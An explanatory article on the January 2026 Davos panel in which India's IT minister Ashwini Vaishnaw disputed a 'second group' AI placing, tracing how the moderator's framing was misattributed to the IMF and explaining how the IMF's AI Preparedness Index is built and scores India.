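# Is India a first-rank AI nation? The January 2026 dispute at Davos over the IMF's preparedness index

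## What does it mean to rank countries on AI?

On 20 January 2026, the moderator of a panel at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, placed India in a second group of AI nations, behind the leaders. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, answered that the country was "clearly in the first group", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Power Play, No Referees* (2026). The press reported his answer as a quarrel with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF's managing director was on the same panel and had just described an IMF index that scores countries on how ready they are for AI.

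Whether Vaishnaw was right depends heavily on what a ranking measures, because national strength in AI can mean several different things.

### The people and the institutions

The World Economic Forum is a not-for-profit organisation in Geneva. It was founded in 1971, according to its *Who we are*, and its meeting in Davos brings together leaders from government, business and elsewhere. Its panels are public conversations and make no decisions.

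Governments set up the IMF in 1944, and 191 countries now belong to it. The IMF says it monitors the world economy, advises its members on policy, trains their officials and can lend them about $1 trillion. Its interest in AI follows from that work, because a government that asks for advice on growth or employment will want to know how AI may affect both and how to prepare.

Kristalina Georgieva, a Bulgarian economist, has been managing director of the IMF since October 2019 and began a second term in October 2024. She was previously chief executive of the World Bank and held senior posts in the European Commission, according to the IMF's *Kristalina Georgieva*. Vaishnaw worked in the Indian civil service and in business before entering politics. He is minister for railways, information and broadcasting, and electronics and information technology, according to the World Economic Forum's *Ashwini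 Vaishnaw*. He still held the electronics and information technology post in late October 2026, when he was defending the government's data protection rules to newspaper editors, according to the Hindustan Times' *Vaishnaw seeks open discussions with editors on DPDP concerns* (2026).

The moderator was Ian Bremmer, an American political scientist. He founded the media company GZERO and Eurasia Group, which advises companies and investors on political risk, according to the World Economic Forum's *Ian Bremmer*. The remaining two speakers were Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Khalid Al-Falih, Saudi Arabia's investment minister.

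### Models, chips and the five layers

Much of what they said concerned models. A model here is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to turn an input into a useful output, such as a question into an answer or an X-ray into a probable diagnosis. It contains a great many numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts gradually until the outputs are good. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. Models with more parameters can generally do more, but they need more memory and computing each time somebody uses them.

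Developers train most AI models, and run the larger ones, on GPUs (graphics processing units). Engineers first designed these chips to draw images on screens, but the chips also suit AI because they carry out thousands of simple calculations at once.

A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago probably is not there now. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, most of which are called "weights", anyone can download and run on their own machines. To use a closed model, customers send their requests to a company that keeps the parameters private.

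Economists also use the term "diffusion" for the spread of AI through firms, public services and households. They care about it because, as Georgieva told the panel, AI is "not so relevant" in a country whose economy it doesn't change.

Vaishnaw divided the AI industry into five layers. The first is applications, the products people use, such as a tool that drafts a bank's replies to its customers. Applications depend on models, which run on chips. The chips sit in data centres, large buildings full of computers, which make up the infrastructure layer together with the networks between them. The last layer is energy, because data centres use a lot of electricity. This is a sensible way to show where the work lies, but it doesn't measure a country's standing, since a country may have firms in all five layers and lead in none. Some layers are also much harder to enter than others, as very few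 companies can make the most advanced chips, while small companies all over the world write applications.

### Readiness, capability and use

A ranking can compare countries on their readiness to adopt AI, their capability to build it, or how much they use it now. Readiness covers what a country needs before it can benefit much from AI: internet connections, schooling, a labour market in which people can change jobs, and laws that fit digital business. Evidence of capability includes research, specialists, chips, data centres and the models themselves. Use is the number of people and firms that have adopted AI.

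The IMF's index measures readiness. The IMF's note on method, *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, describes the index as focused on preparedness for adoption "rather than on invention leadership". Smith was talking about the other two when he told the panel that the United States and China compete on two levels, over who makes the best chips and models and over whose technology spreads through the rest of the world. Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* compares nine indexes and sorts them into "supply" and "demand", with some that cover both. The IMF's index falls under demand, and a Stanford University tool that Vaishnaw's side of the argument relies on falls under supply. None of the nine measures use alone.

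China's case shows how widely the measures can differ. Georgieva called the country's capabilities "very potent" but said it could not come very high in the IMF's ranking.

A country's readiness for AI can also differ from its use of AI. Georgieva described an IMF review that compared the demand for AI skills with the supply of them in each country. She would not fully vouch for it, but it found that some countries had plenty of skilled people whom the economy was not absorbing. Such a country is ready in one respect but benefits little from it. A country can also use AI without being ready for it, because anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use a chatbot that a foreign company built, whatever the state of the local universities or courts.

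Use seems the simplest of the three to measure. Smith told the panel that, in Microsoft's data, 25% of people in the global North used generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code), compared with 14% in the global South, and that the gap was widening (Markovitz, Letzing and colleagues, *Live from Davos 2026*, 2026). These figures do not show how much each user gets out of AI. A student who asks for help with an essay counts the same as an engineer who hands over half her day's work.

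Whether to look at readiness, capability or use depends on the decision being made. A labour ministry planning to retrain workers has good reason to look at readiness, while a government that fears dependence on foreign suppliers needs to know about capability. An economist studying AI's effect on output should start with use. "First group" could mean first in any of the three. Georgieva's phrase for the leading countries, those who "make it happen", suggests capability, but the index she was describing measures readiness.

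### How a composite index works

Researchers cannot observe readiness or capability directly, so they combine many separate measures of each into a composite index, which gives each country a single number. The standard manual is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Its introduction compares these indexes to mathematical models and says that they depend more on the builder's craftsmanship than on accepted scientific rules.

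The builder of an index begins by choosing the measures. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* advises builders to expect this, together with defining the concept, to take up to two thirds of the total time. That seems right, because no later step can restore what the builder left out at the start.

Next the builder has to put the measures on a common scale, since one cannot add broadband lines to university degrees. A common method is min-max normalisation, which gives the lowest country 0, the highest 1, and every other country a score in between:

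score = (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is the country's own figure, min is the lowest figure in the sample and max the highest. Suppose that Ruritania, an invented country, has 20 broadband subscriptions for every 100 inhabitants, and that the figures across the world run from 2 to 50. Ruritania scores (20 − 2) / (50 − 2), which is 18/48, or 0.375. (Where a low figure is the good one, as with the price of internet access, the builder turns the scale round.)

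The builder then weights the measures and averages them. If the only other measure is research on AI, on which Ruritania scores 0.90, equal weights give it an index of 0.64, the average of 0.90 and its broadband score of 0.375. A neighbouring country has 41 broadband subscriptions per 100 inhabitants, which gives it 0.81, and it scores 0.50 on research. Its average is 0.66, so it ranks above Ruritania. If the builder instead gives research twice the weight of broadband, Ruritania rises to 0.73 and the neighbour falls to 0.60, so their order reverses even though the data for both countries are the same.

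A change in one country's data can also reverse the order of two others. Suppose the weights are equal again, but the country at the top of the broadband table reports 98 subscriptions instead of 50. Ruritania's broadband score drops to 18/96, or 0.19, and its neighbour's to 0.41. Ruritania now leads by 0.54 to 0.45, although neither country has gained or lost a single connection. The new maximum has stretched the broadband scale and shrunk the differences between the other countries' scores, which has much the same effect as giving broadband a smaller weight. The European Commission tells index builders to look for outliers before rescaling and to consider treating them, for instance by giving the extreme country the next-highest value. Training slides from the European Commission (2023) add that different methods of rescaling may produce different rankings from the same data.

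A plain average also lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another. Excellent universities can offset a poor electricity supply in the overall score. Index builders who dislike this may use a geometric average, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so that a country with a zero on any measure gets zero overall.

The OECD's handbook on composite indexes lists as one of their drawbacks that the choice of measures and weights "could be the subject of political dispute". It also quotes a description of two schools of thought. The first holds that a summary number can capture something real and is very useful for getting the attention of the press and politicians. The second would stop at a well-chosen list of separate measures, because its members regard the weights as arbitrary. I think the second school has the better case when two countries' scores are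 close, as those of Ruritania and its neighbour are. Its case is much weaker when the scores are far apart, because a country that beats another on every measure will beat it under any set of positive weights.

The meaning of a rank also depends on how many countries are included. The nine efforts in Puerta Pereira's comparison use from 12 to 122 indicators and cover from 19 to more than 180 countries. A country ranked tenth would be in the middle of the smallest group but near the top of the largest.

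### Totals and amounts per inhabitant

Someone building an index can measure AI talent by counting a country's specialists or by dividing that count by the population. This choice can reverse the ranking, even though both are measures of talent. The three countries below are invented, and their scores come from the min-max formula.

| Country | Inhabitants | AI specialists | Score on the total | Specialists per million inhabitants | Score per inhabitant |
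|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000 million | 400,000 | 1.00 | 400 | 0.00 |
| Medium | 50 million | 100,000 | 0.20 | 2,000 | 0.35 |
| Small | 5 million | 25,000 | 0.00 | 5,000 | 1.00 |

Large comes first on the total and last per inhabitant. Both scores are correct.

The European Commission recommends scaling measures by population, economic output or some other gauge of size, and treats a strong correlation between an index and population as a possible sign of bias. This is surely the right advice for measuring readiness and use, since a hundred million connected neighbours don't help a family without a connection. I am less sure that it holds for capability. Training a given frontier model takes the same chips and electricity in a country of five million people as in a country of a billion, and the finished model can serve both. Capability depends on whether a country can assemble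 enough specialists, machines and money in absolute terms, and dividing by population hides that.

The Global AI Index from Tortoise Media, a British news organisation, combines totals ("scale") with amounts relative to population or the economy ("intensity"), as Puerta Pereira explains. The blend is reasonable, but a reader who sees only the final score cannot tell whether scale or intensity accounts for a country's rank.

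Georgieva explained China's position in the IMF's ranking by saying that the country "is so big". Taken literally, this cannot be quite right, because a country of a billion people where everyone had broadband would score as well on broadband access as a city-state where everyone had it. She also named the United States, with more than 300 million inhabitants, among the top three, alongside Denmark and Singapore. But size has an indirect effect. The figure for a very populous country is usually an average of rich cities and poor villages, which lower it, whereas Singapore has almost no countryside.

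## Did the IMF put India in the second group?

The IMF did not put India in the second group. Georgieva described three categories of country and never assigned India to any of them. Bremmer made the assignment himself and attributed it to her. Several Indian news organisations then reported it as her view or the IMF's and left out the correction she made later in the same session.

The evidence for this is Digital Watch's transcript of the panel, which ran from 16:30 to 17:15 on Tuesday 20 January. The transcript gets some single words wrong. Al-Falih appears to speak of "Option 2030" when he must have meant Vision 2030, his government's development plan. Vaishnaw appears to want tools for detecting "defects", but Business Standard's *India is in top tier of AI economies, not second rung* (2026) gives the word as "deepfakes", which makes much better sense. The exchange about the groups is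 still coherent from one speaker to the next. The full audio is on the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2026* (2026) page.

### Georgieva's three categories

Bremmer began by asking Georgieva how AI was changing power around the world. She replied that the IMF had built an index of countries' readiness, and that she "would put them in three categories": those that make AI happen, those that watch it happen, and those that ask "what the heck is happening". This is a variation on an old joke about three kinds of people, and she treated it as a joke, introducing her next remarks with "on a serious note".

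Those remarks concerned the index itself, which ranks countries on physical infrastructure, workforce skills, diffusion, and regulation and ethics. She said only "a very small group" was at the top, behind the United States, Denmark and Singapore. She then gave examples of emerging economies with "comparative strength", first Saudi Arabia and then India, "because of the bet on IT that India is making". She described these economies as "in the higher spectrum". Low-income countries and many middle-income ones, she said, were "way, way behind" on all four measures.

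"Higher spectrum" could mean the upper part of the whole ranking or of the emerging economies. The second reading fits better, since she was talking about emerging economies. On either reading, India was outside the very small group at the top and well above the countries at the bottom. A listener who had to choose one of her three categories for India would probably have chosen the middle one, so Bremmer's inference was a fair guess. But she had not put India in that category herself, and she had given no rule for turning a place in the ranking into a category.

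### Bremmer's second grouping

Bremmer took up the three categories but changed which countries were in them. "First category, we've got the US and China," he said. Georgieva had just explained that China could not come very high in the IMF's ranking, and Bremmer left out Denmark and Singapore, two of her top three. He discussed the strained relations between America and Europe when he got to the second group, so he evidently had European countries in mind.

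Bremmer was sorting countries by their weight in world politics. He put two competing powers in the first group and other important countries that have to deal with both in the second. This division is sensible for a political scientist, but it has little to do with AI readiness. Being in the second group is also not much of an insult if much of Europe is there too.

After two answers from Smith, he turned to Vaishnaw. He praised India's talent and growth, then said the country was "clearly in the second grouping that Kristalina's talking about". This was only the premise of a question about foreign policy. He said such a country had to think to some degree about aligning itself with the United States or China, and asked how far India could chart its own course.

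### Vaishnaw's reply

Vaishnaw disputed the premise. "Actually, clearly in the first group," he said. He first argued that India was working on all five layers of the AI industry and making "very good progress" in each. He named no other country for comparison, and a country that starts from a low base can progress quickly while remaining far behind.

He then turned to applications, where he said India would "probably" become the biggest supplier of services in the world. He described a supplier going to a company, learning how it works, and using AI to provide the service it needs. If this forecast comes true, it will be a strong reason to put India in the first group, but it does not show where India stood in January 2026.

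His third argument would change what membership of the first group means. He said that the return on investment in AI comes from such services and not from "creating a very large model". Models of 20 or 50 billion parameters could do 95% of the work, he said, and India already had a "bouquet" of them in use in several sectors. Bremmer's first group consisted of the countries with the most powerful technology, but Vaishnaw wanted to judge countries by what they gain from it, which would make the lack of a frontier model matter much less. His argument depends on whether small models can really do that much of the work. It also depends on whether India is getting more out of them than other countries are, and he offered no evidence of that.

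Finally, he said, "I don't know what the IMF criteria has been," and added that Stanford ranked India third for AI penetration, preparedness and talent. He immediately corrected the talent ranking to second. Stanford's tool compares countries' AI activity, so a high rank on it can't show that the IMF has misjudged India's readiness.

The remark about criteria is odd, since Georgieva had listed all four from the same platform a few minutes earlier. Vaishnaw's officials had also seen them before. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *AI Preparedness Index* (2024) is a reply that Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, gave in November 2024 to two members of parliament. They had asked about India's place on the IMF index and named the four criteria in their question. Vaishnaw may not have remembered a written question from fourteen months before, or he may have been expressing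 doubt about the result.

He could have made a fair case on the IMF's own terms, but he never connected his government's policies with the index. Diffusion was one of Georgieva's four headings, and he had just told the panel that his government aimed to make it happen "in a very big way". Later in the session he described a programme to train 10 million people in AI skills, which is relevant to the second heading. He also explained his "techno-legal" approach to regulation, in which the government backs its laws with technical tools, for instance to reduce bias in models.

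Vaishnaw ended by rejecting "your classification in the second bouquet". "Your" most naturally refers to Bremmer, who had asked the question and put India in the second group. But Vaishnaw had mentioned the IMF only two sentences before, and he may well have believed that Bremmer was passing on an IMF finding. Some reporters understandably thought he was answering Georgieva.

Bremmer did not defend the placing, but asked how AI fitted into India's role in the world. Vaishnaw answered that a very large model gives a country no geopolitical power, since India could carry on with its own models if somebody switched off a foreign one. He added that the companies building the largest models might go bankrupt.

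### Saudi Arabia's claim and Georgieva's answer

The groups came up again when Bremmer suggested to Al-Falih that Saudi Arabia was "kind of starting from scratch". Al-Falih disagreed, and told Georgieva, "We're in your first category." He said that 70% of Saudis were under 35 and that most of them were as comfortable with digital technology as people anywhere. The government, he said, had begun work on policy, regulation and data centres years earlier. It had a ministry-level authority for data and AI, and had been among the first to propose national guidelines on AI ethics within UNESCO. A state-backed company was developing an Arabic language model. He added that AI had cut the time needed to diagnose diabetic eye disease by 80%, and that a Saudi energy company had used it to reduce the chemicals in its desalination by 30%.

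His case matches her four headings better than Vaishnaw's does. It includes a young and digitally fluent population for skills, data centres for infrastructure, hospitals and desalination for diffusion, and the authority and guidelines for regulation and ethics. But he too made no comparison with the countries at the top. He had said earlier that American companies were ahead in the technology, so he can't have meant that a country had to match the United States to be in the first category.

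Georgieva replied to both ministers, "I have not declared either India or Saudi Arabia in the second category," and added that she would "accept your claim". Vaishnaw thanked her. Bremmer joked that everyone would be in the first category from now on, with "participation prizes", and Georgieva answered, "I'm not gonna go that far."

The first part of her reply is factual, and her opening remarks support it. Her acceptance of the claim is much weaker evidence about India. She accepted two countries in a single sentence, mentioned neither the ranking nor any other test, and was sitting beside ministers from both. She was being polite, and perhaps trying to get the discussion moving again. Still, she did not accept Bremmer's joke, so she had not given up the idea that some countries lead and others don't.

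### The press coverage

The broadcaster NDTV's first report, *India In First Group Of AI Powers*, described Vaishnaw as pushing back against remarks by Georgieva "that placed India in a 'second grouping'". A story from the news agency ANI, printed in Lokmat Times as *At Davos, Ashwini Vaishnaw pushes back* (2026), went further and described him as "addressing the IMF chief directly". A note beneath it said the newspaper had published the story automatically from the agency's feed without an editor's review, a practice that can spread one reporter's misreading widely.

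Republic Bharat's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Pushes Back Against IMF Chief's 'Second-Tier AI' Tag for India* (2026) was more cautious in its text than in its headline, referring to a characterisation "attributed to" the IMF. Storyboard18, which drew on a report by Moneycontrol, gave Georgieva's comments on India quite accurately, but opened with the IMF's "classification of India as a second-tier country". Its account of Bremmer's question did not name the person who had described India as second. It also called the index "newly created", although Indian members of parliament had asked about it in 2024.

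Kanchwala (2026), in *'India Clearly In First Group Of AI Powers'*, came closest to the transcript. She wrote that Vaishnaw had challenged remarks by the moderator, at a panel where Georgieva "was also present". But her headline presented him as countering the IMF, and she credited Georgieva with separating the US and China from the rest, a distinction Bremmer had made.

The reports also disagree about when and where Vaishnaw spoke. The news agency UNI said he spoke on the "sidelines" of the meeting, while *Clearly in The First Group*, an article from the Indian stockbroker Angel One, dated the panel to November.

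| Report | Whose placing it was | When and where Vaishnaw spoke |
|---|---|---|
| NDTV, first report | Georgieva's | Tuesday, on the sidelines |
| UNI | Georgieva's | Tuesday, on the sidelines |
| Lokmat Times (ANI) | Georgieva's | Wednesday, on the panel |
| Business Standard | Georgieva's | Wednesday, on the panel |
| Storyboard18 | The IMF's | On the panel, no day given |
| Angel One | The IMF's | 20 November, on the panel |
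| Kanchwala | The moderator's | On the panel, no day given |

Vaishnaw's own ministry confirms in Digital India's *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI* (2026) that he spoke on the panel on 20 January. The mistaken Wednesday date may come from social media, where Vaishnaw and the government's press office both posted his main points on the 21st. Placing his remarks on the sidelines is a more serious mistake than getting the day wrong, because a reader who pictures him talking to journalists in a corridor has no reason to wonder what Georgieva said in return.

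Some of the quotations are unreliable too. NDTV shortened Vaishnaw's remarks about the IMF and Stanford to two sentences and printed them as his words. Kanchwala used both the short version and the longer one from the transcript, as though he had said the same thing twice. Srivastava (2026), in *India Clearly in First Tier of AI Leaders*, quoted him as saying that nobody would accept India as "a second-class player". That phrase is not in the transcript, though he may have said it on another occasion. Journalists introduced the term "second-tier", which appeared in several headlines, while the panellists spoke of groups, categories and bouquets.

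NDTV's first report, the ANI story, Business Standard and Kanchwala all omitted Georgieva's statement that she had not put India in the second category. Markovitz and colleagues' summary of the session for the Forum's live blog left out the dispute. Digital Watch's summary, on the same page as the transcript, lists Georgieva and Vaishnaw as disagreeing over India's classification but doesn't mention her denial. She made the denial late in the session, in reply to the Saudi minister, so a journalist working only from Vaishnaw's speech would have missed it.

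### Georgieva's second correction

She soon had another chance. NDTV's Vishnu Som interviewed her at Davos, and NDTV's *'It Was The Moderator'* (2026) reported her calling the affair a "small hiccup". "The moderator was speculating," she said, and the IMF thought India "one of the major forces in developing AI". (The article dates her comments to Tuesday and also to the day after the panel, which cannot both be right.)

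"Speculating" is a little unfair to Bremmer, who had drawn a natural conclusion from her own account of the ranking, but he was wrong to present that conclusion as hers. Her new description of India also concerns capability rather than readiness.

The correction had a mixed effect. A later account by NDTV (2026) attributed India's placing in the second group to Bremmer, but it also attributed to him the phrase "Tier 2 AI power", which he had not used. On 23 January the news agency IANS reported Georgieva's praise for India at some length, including her view that its prospects in AI were "remarkable". The same story, *WEF 2026* (2026), still said Vaishnaw had been answering "remarks by Georgieva" about a second grouping.

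### The claim in an official paper

Three weeks after Davos, the government published the claim as fact. "India is in the first group of AI-ready nations," its Press Information Bureau (PIB) wrote in *AI@Work* (2026) on 12 February, citing progress across the five layers. Vaishnaw had said "first group" without specifying first in what, whereas "AI-ready" makes it a claim about readiness.

The same paper then cites the IMF's index in India's favour. A table of international rankings gives India's IMF score as 49.3 (0.493 on the IMF's scale of 0 to 1), against an average of 42.1 for other emerging and developing economies. The bureau comments that India is "better positioned to adopt and benefit" from AI. This is a fair use of the score, and it agrees with Georgieva's statement at Davos that India is strong among emerging economies. But the comparison leaves out rich countries, so it doesn't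 show that India is in the first group of all countries.

In the column headed "India's ranking", the bureau's table lists India as third on Stanford's list and 27th on the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford. For the IMF's index it gives a score instead of a rank, so readers can't see how far India is from the top. Ranking 27th is respectable, but it doesn't fit well with a claim to be in the first group on readiness. Elsewhere in the paper, the bureau wrote more modestly that global benchmarks show India "emerging as a relatively well-positioned economy", and its own figures support that description better than the stronger claim.

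### Georgieva in Delhi

Georgieva went to New Delhi the following week for the AI Impact Summit, a large international meeting hosted by the Indian government. In her speech on 19 February, which the IMF summarised in *A Global Vision for Indian AI* (2026), she told her hosts that India was "on the forefront of making things happen". That is close to her Davos phrase for the leading countries, and she may have chosen it with the quarrel in mind.

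She also made an argument about models that was close to Vaishnaw's. She said that while others pursue large language models "with maximum complexity", India puts practicality, accessibility and reach first. Her examples were a woman in Nagaland, in the far north-east, who could get a diagnosis from a photograph on her phone, and a farmer in dry Kutch who could learn which crop to plant. She compared the opportunity to India's role in fighting HIV, when its drug companies made treatment much cheaper for poor countries. But she also warned that AI might replace young call-centre workers and IT graduates. India has many of both, and they belong to the industry that Vaishnaw expects to supply the world with AI services.

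On a panel the next day she said she had come "to embrace India's proposition of democratizing AI", so that other developing countries could learn from it. Countries that move fast on digital infrastructure, skills and adoption could do twice as well as those that don't, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026). Metro Vaartha's *India super-fortunate to have young people embracing AI, policymakers giving digital push* reported that she called India "super fortunate" in its young population.

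In Business Today's *What IMF chief said on inequality, job disruption* (2026), an interviewer described an "AI arms race" in which the United States, China and India were taking different paths, and asked her whether India's was right. "For India, this is the right way," she answered. She said the country had already built public digital systems, including a digital identity for 1.4 billion people, and it made sense to follow them with models designed for health, education and public services. Other developing countries, she said, might find this more useful than America's corporate approach or China's. In Bangkok on 5 March she again credited India with helping to bring AI to developing countries, according to IANS's *India helping democratise AI for developing world*.

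These remarks are warm and sometimes specific, but they don't rank India. Georgieva praised the country for choosing a path that suits its circumstances and that poorer countries could copy, and a country in either group could equally deserve that praise. She was also a guest of the government and the head of an institution to which India belongs, so she was never likely to reject her hosts' claim publicly.

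### Later versions of the claim

By the summer, a report cited in IANS's *India positioning itself as key player in global AI ecosystem* (2026) had called India an emerging "third force" beside the United States and China. This is more flattering than Bremmer's description, because it separates India from the other countries he had put in the second group. But it still puts the two leaders in a class of their own, and "emerging" implies that India has some way to go.

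The communications minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, has reasoned about the size of models as Vaishnaw did. He said on 9 October that the true measure of AI is the number of human lives it improves, not the size of its models, according to Prokerala's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026). Because Scindia's measure is a total, a country of 1.4 billion people could do very well on it even if AI helped a smaller share of its population than in Denmark or Singapore.

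## How does the IMF index work, and where does it place India?

India scores 0.49 on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index (AIPI), which runs from 0 to 1, and ranks 72nd of 174 economies. Its score is above the average for emerging economies but well below those of the three countries Georgieva named as leaders.

The index first appeared in an IMF staff paper in January 2024, and the IMF opened a public dashboard of the scores that June. *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge* (Melina, 2024) presents the dashboard as a tool for working out which policies would spread the gains from AI, and notes that richer economies tend to be better equipped. The IMF is concerned that AI may widen the gap between rich and poor countries. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI could add more than twice as much to growth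 in advanced economies as in low-income ones. It finds that better preparation would narrow the difference but probably not close it.

### From 29 measures to one number

IMF staff took their data from eight institutions, including the World Bank, several United Nations bodies and the World Economic Forum. They sorted the measures into four groups, or dimensions.

The first dimension, digital infrastructure, mostly measures the number of internet users, mobile subscribers, and fixed and wireless broadband subscriptions per 100 inhabitants. It also includes the cost of internet access as a share of income, the use of mobile phones for payments, and the quality of the government's online services. The second, human capital and labour market policies, covers schooling, digital skills, the share of graduates in science and engineering, and how easily workers can change jobs or retrain. The third,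 innovation and economic integration, includes research spending, bank credit to the private sector, tariffs, and the freedom of people and capital to cross borders. The last, regulation and ethics, covers how well the law adapts to digital business, how effective the government is, and how far citizens can hold it to account.

IMF staff rescale each measure with the min-max formula, average the measures within each dimension, and then average the four dimensions. Each dimension therefore makes up a quarter of the final score, however many measures it contains. The IMF lists 29 lines of data, divided very unevenly among the dimensions, so some lines affect the score far more than others. The weights below follow from this method if each line counts once.

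| Dimension | Lines of data | Weight of each line in the final score | Lines from surveys of perceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 10 | 2.5% | 2 |
| Human capital and labour market policies | 11 | 2.3% | 5 |
| Innovation and economic integration | 6 | 4.2% | 1 |
| Regulation and ethics | 2 | 12.5% | 2 |

A survey question about how well a country's laws suit digital business thus counts five times as much as broadband subscriptions. (One of the two lines on regulation combines government effectiveness with "voice and accountability". If IMF staff averaged these as separate measures, each of the three regulation measures would have a weight of 8.3%, still more than three times broadband's.) Surveys of perceptions make up about a third of the lines but 45% of the score.

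IMF staff checked their simple averages against principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of measures on which countries differ most. The IMF reports that the results were equivalent, which supports the weights used within each dimension. But the check also weights the four dimensions equally, so it doesn't test that choice, and it can't show whether the staff chose the right measures.

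Some of the choices look dated. Fixed telephone lines count as much as wireless broadband, which lowers the score of any country whose people went straight to mobile phones. The staff used the latest year available for each measure, which can be old. Most of the IMF's links to the World Economic Forum's surveys lead to figures for 2017 to 2019, so an index "as of 2023" may contain opinions from before ChatGPT existed.

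Hardly anything in the index measures AI itself. It does not count GPUs, data centres or models. The closest indicator is a United Nations measure based on scientific publications and patents in advanced technologies, which has a weight of about 4%. This is consistent with the IMF's aim of measuring how easily a country could adopt AI, since a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool needs a good internet connection and trained staff wherever the tool was made. But with these weights, India could build a frontier model next year and its score would barely change.

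### India's score in four parts

IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, lists India 72nd with a score of 0.49. It lists Singapore at 0.80, Denmark at 0.78 and the United States at 0.77. China is 31st with 0.63, Sri Lanka 92nd with 0.43 and Bangladesh 113th with 0.38. Deccan Chronicle's *India scores lower than some Asian peers in AI preparedness* rounds China's score up to 0.64 and breaks six countries' scores into their four parts.

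| Country | Digital infrastructure | Human capital and labour market | Innovation and integration | Regulation and ethics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| United States | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| United Kingdom | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| China | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Indonesia | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
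| India | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.49 |

India's score of 0.11 for digital infrastructure is out of 0.25, not 1. The dimension scores add up to the total, within 0.01 for rounding, and *Beyond the AI Divide* (Mandon, 2025), a World Bank study of the index, confirms that each dimension contributes at most 0.25. India gets about 44% of the maximum for digital infrastructure, 48% for human capital, 44% for innovation and 60% for regulation and ethics.

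India trails the United States by 0.06 or 0.07 on every dimension, so no single reform would close the gap. If India had the maximum score for digital infrastructure and nothing else changed, its overall score would be 0.63, about the same as China's current score.

The even spread also makes it hard to dispute India's position by arguing about the weights. The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore are ahead of India on all four dimensions, and China is ahead on three and level on the fourth. An Indian minister who wanted a higher ranking would have to object to the measures themselves.

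India's exact rank is much less certain than its distance from the top. Sri Lanka and India are 20 places apart but differ by only 0.06 points, so each hundredth of a point corresponds to about three places. A small error in a couple of surveys could easily move India from 72nd to 66th or 78th, but it could not plausibly move India into the top ten. The IMF advises people to treat the index as "an indicative measure" that can point to areas for improvement, and not to use it for ranking. It adds that nobody yet knows what institutions an economy needs in order to use AI throughout, and that no accepted international standard exists for such an index. Many people have still used it to rank countries, including the IMF's managing director at Davos.

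### The 2024 revision

When the IMF revised the index on 23 December 2024, it withdrew the overall scores of nine economies that lacked more than three quarters of the data for one of the dimensions: Afghanistan, Macao, the Maldives, Puerto Rico, São Tomé and Príncipe, Somalia, South Sudan, Taiwan and Uzbekistan. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, therefore has no AI preparedness score. The rule is lenient, since a country can receive a score for human capital with only three of the eleven figures.

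The IMF mentions no change to any other country's score, so India's rank can only have improved, by one place for each withdrawn economy that had been above it. Civil Services Chronicle's *Artificial Intelligence Preparedness Index (AIPI) 2024* lists Afghanistan as 173rd and India's score as 0.492. South Sudan was evidently last. That leaves seven withdrawn economies that could have been above India, so it cannot have risen higher than 65th. I would guess that it rose about three places, because Macao, Taiwan and Puerto Rico are the richest of the seven.

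A lower figure for India, 80th place, has also circulated. Two members of parliament gave it when they asked the government about the index in November 2024. The revision doesn't explain this figure, because it came a month after the question and could not have pushed India down in any case. In its reply, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology neither confirmed nor corrected the figure. It referred instead to what it called "the most reliable ranking in AI", and cited Stanford University and the software site GitHub.

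The IMF does not seem to have published a newer edition. The Press Information Bureau's February 2026 paper gave India 0.493, the same score within rounding. When Georgieva spoke at Davos, the published data were therefore about two years old, and nothing India had done since 2023 could have affected them.

### Georgieva's description and the published index

Georgieva was summarising the index in a live discussion, and her summary differs from the published version in several ways. The published index does not contain her three categories. Its dashboard groups economies as advanced, emerging or low-income, regardless of their AIPI scores, and lists India as emerging. These groups can't be her categories under other names, because the IMF counts about forty economies as advanced and she said the top group was very small. DP Tribune's *US tops world ratings for AI preparedness*, which reprints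 a Fox News story, also mentions five brackets of scores, which are probably the colour bands on the dashboard's map. Neither scheme has a class of countries that make AI happen.

She also listed diffusion as one of the four components, but the published index has innovation and economic integration in its place. She may have meant that open trade and available credit help technology spread, which is reasonable. But the index does not measure how many firms or people use AI. Its closest measure is the use of mobile phones for payments, an older technology. Even rapid diffusion of AI would therefore not directly raise India's AIPI score.

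She listed the leaders as the United States, Denmark and Singapore, the reverse of the published order. The difference hardly matters, since the three scores are within 0.03 of each other.

Her remark that China is too big to rank very high is a more serious problem. China ranks 31st, in the top fifth of the list, so "not very high" is a little harsh. Nearly every measure in the index is a per-person amount, a share, or an opinion, and none of these falls automatically as a country grows. The count of publications and patents is the most likely exception, and a bigger country should do better on it.

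China scores 0.19 for digital infrastructure, slightly above the United States. This suggests that poor rural areas aren't pulling down China's averages, because the effect would show most clearly in the figures for internet connections. India has about as many people as China but scores 0.11, so population can't be the main explanation for either country's score.

China's rank reflects its politics and trade policy much more than its size. It scores 0.07 below the United States on regulation and ethics, which accounts for more than half of the total gap between them. The measures there include citizens' voice and the government's accountability, on which a one-party state will score poorly. Mandon adds that the index may underestimate China on innovation, because countries also lose points there for tariffs, other trade barriers and limits on the movement of capital and workers. A country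 can have all of these restrictions and still have very inventive firms.

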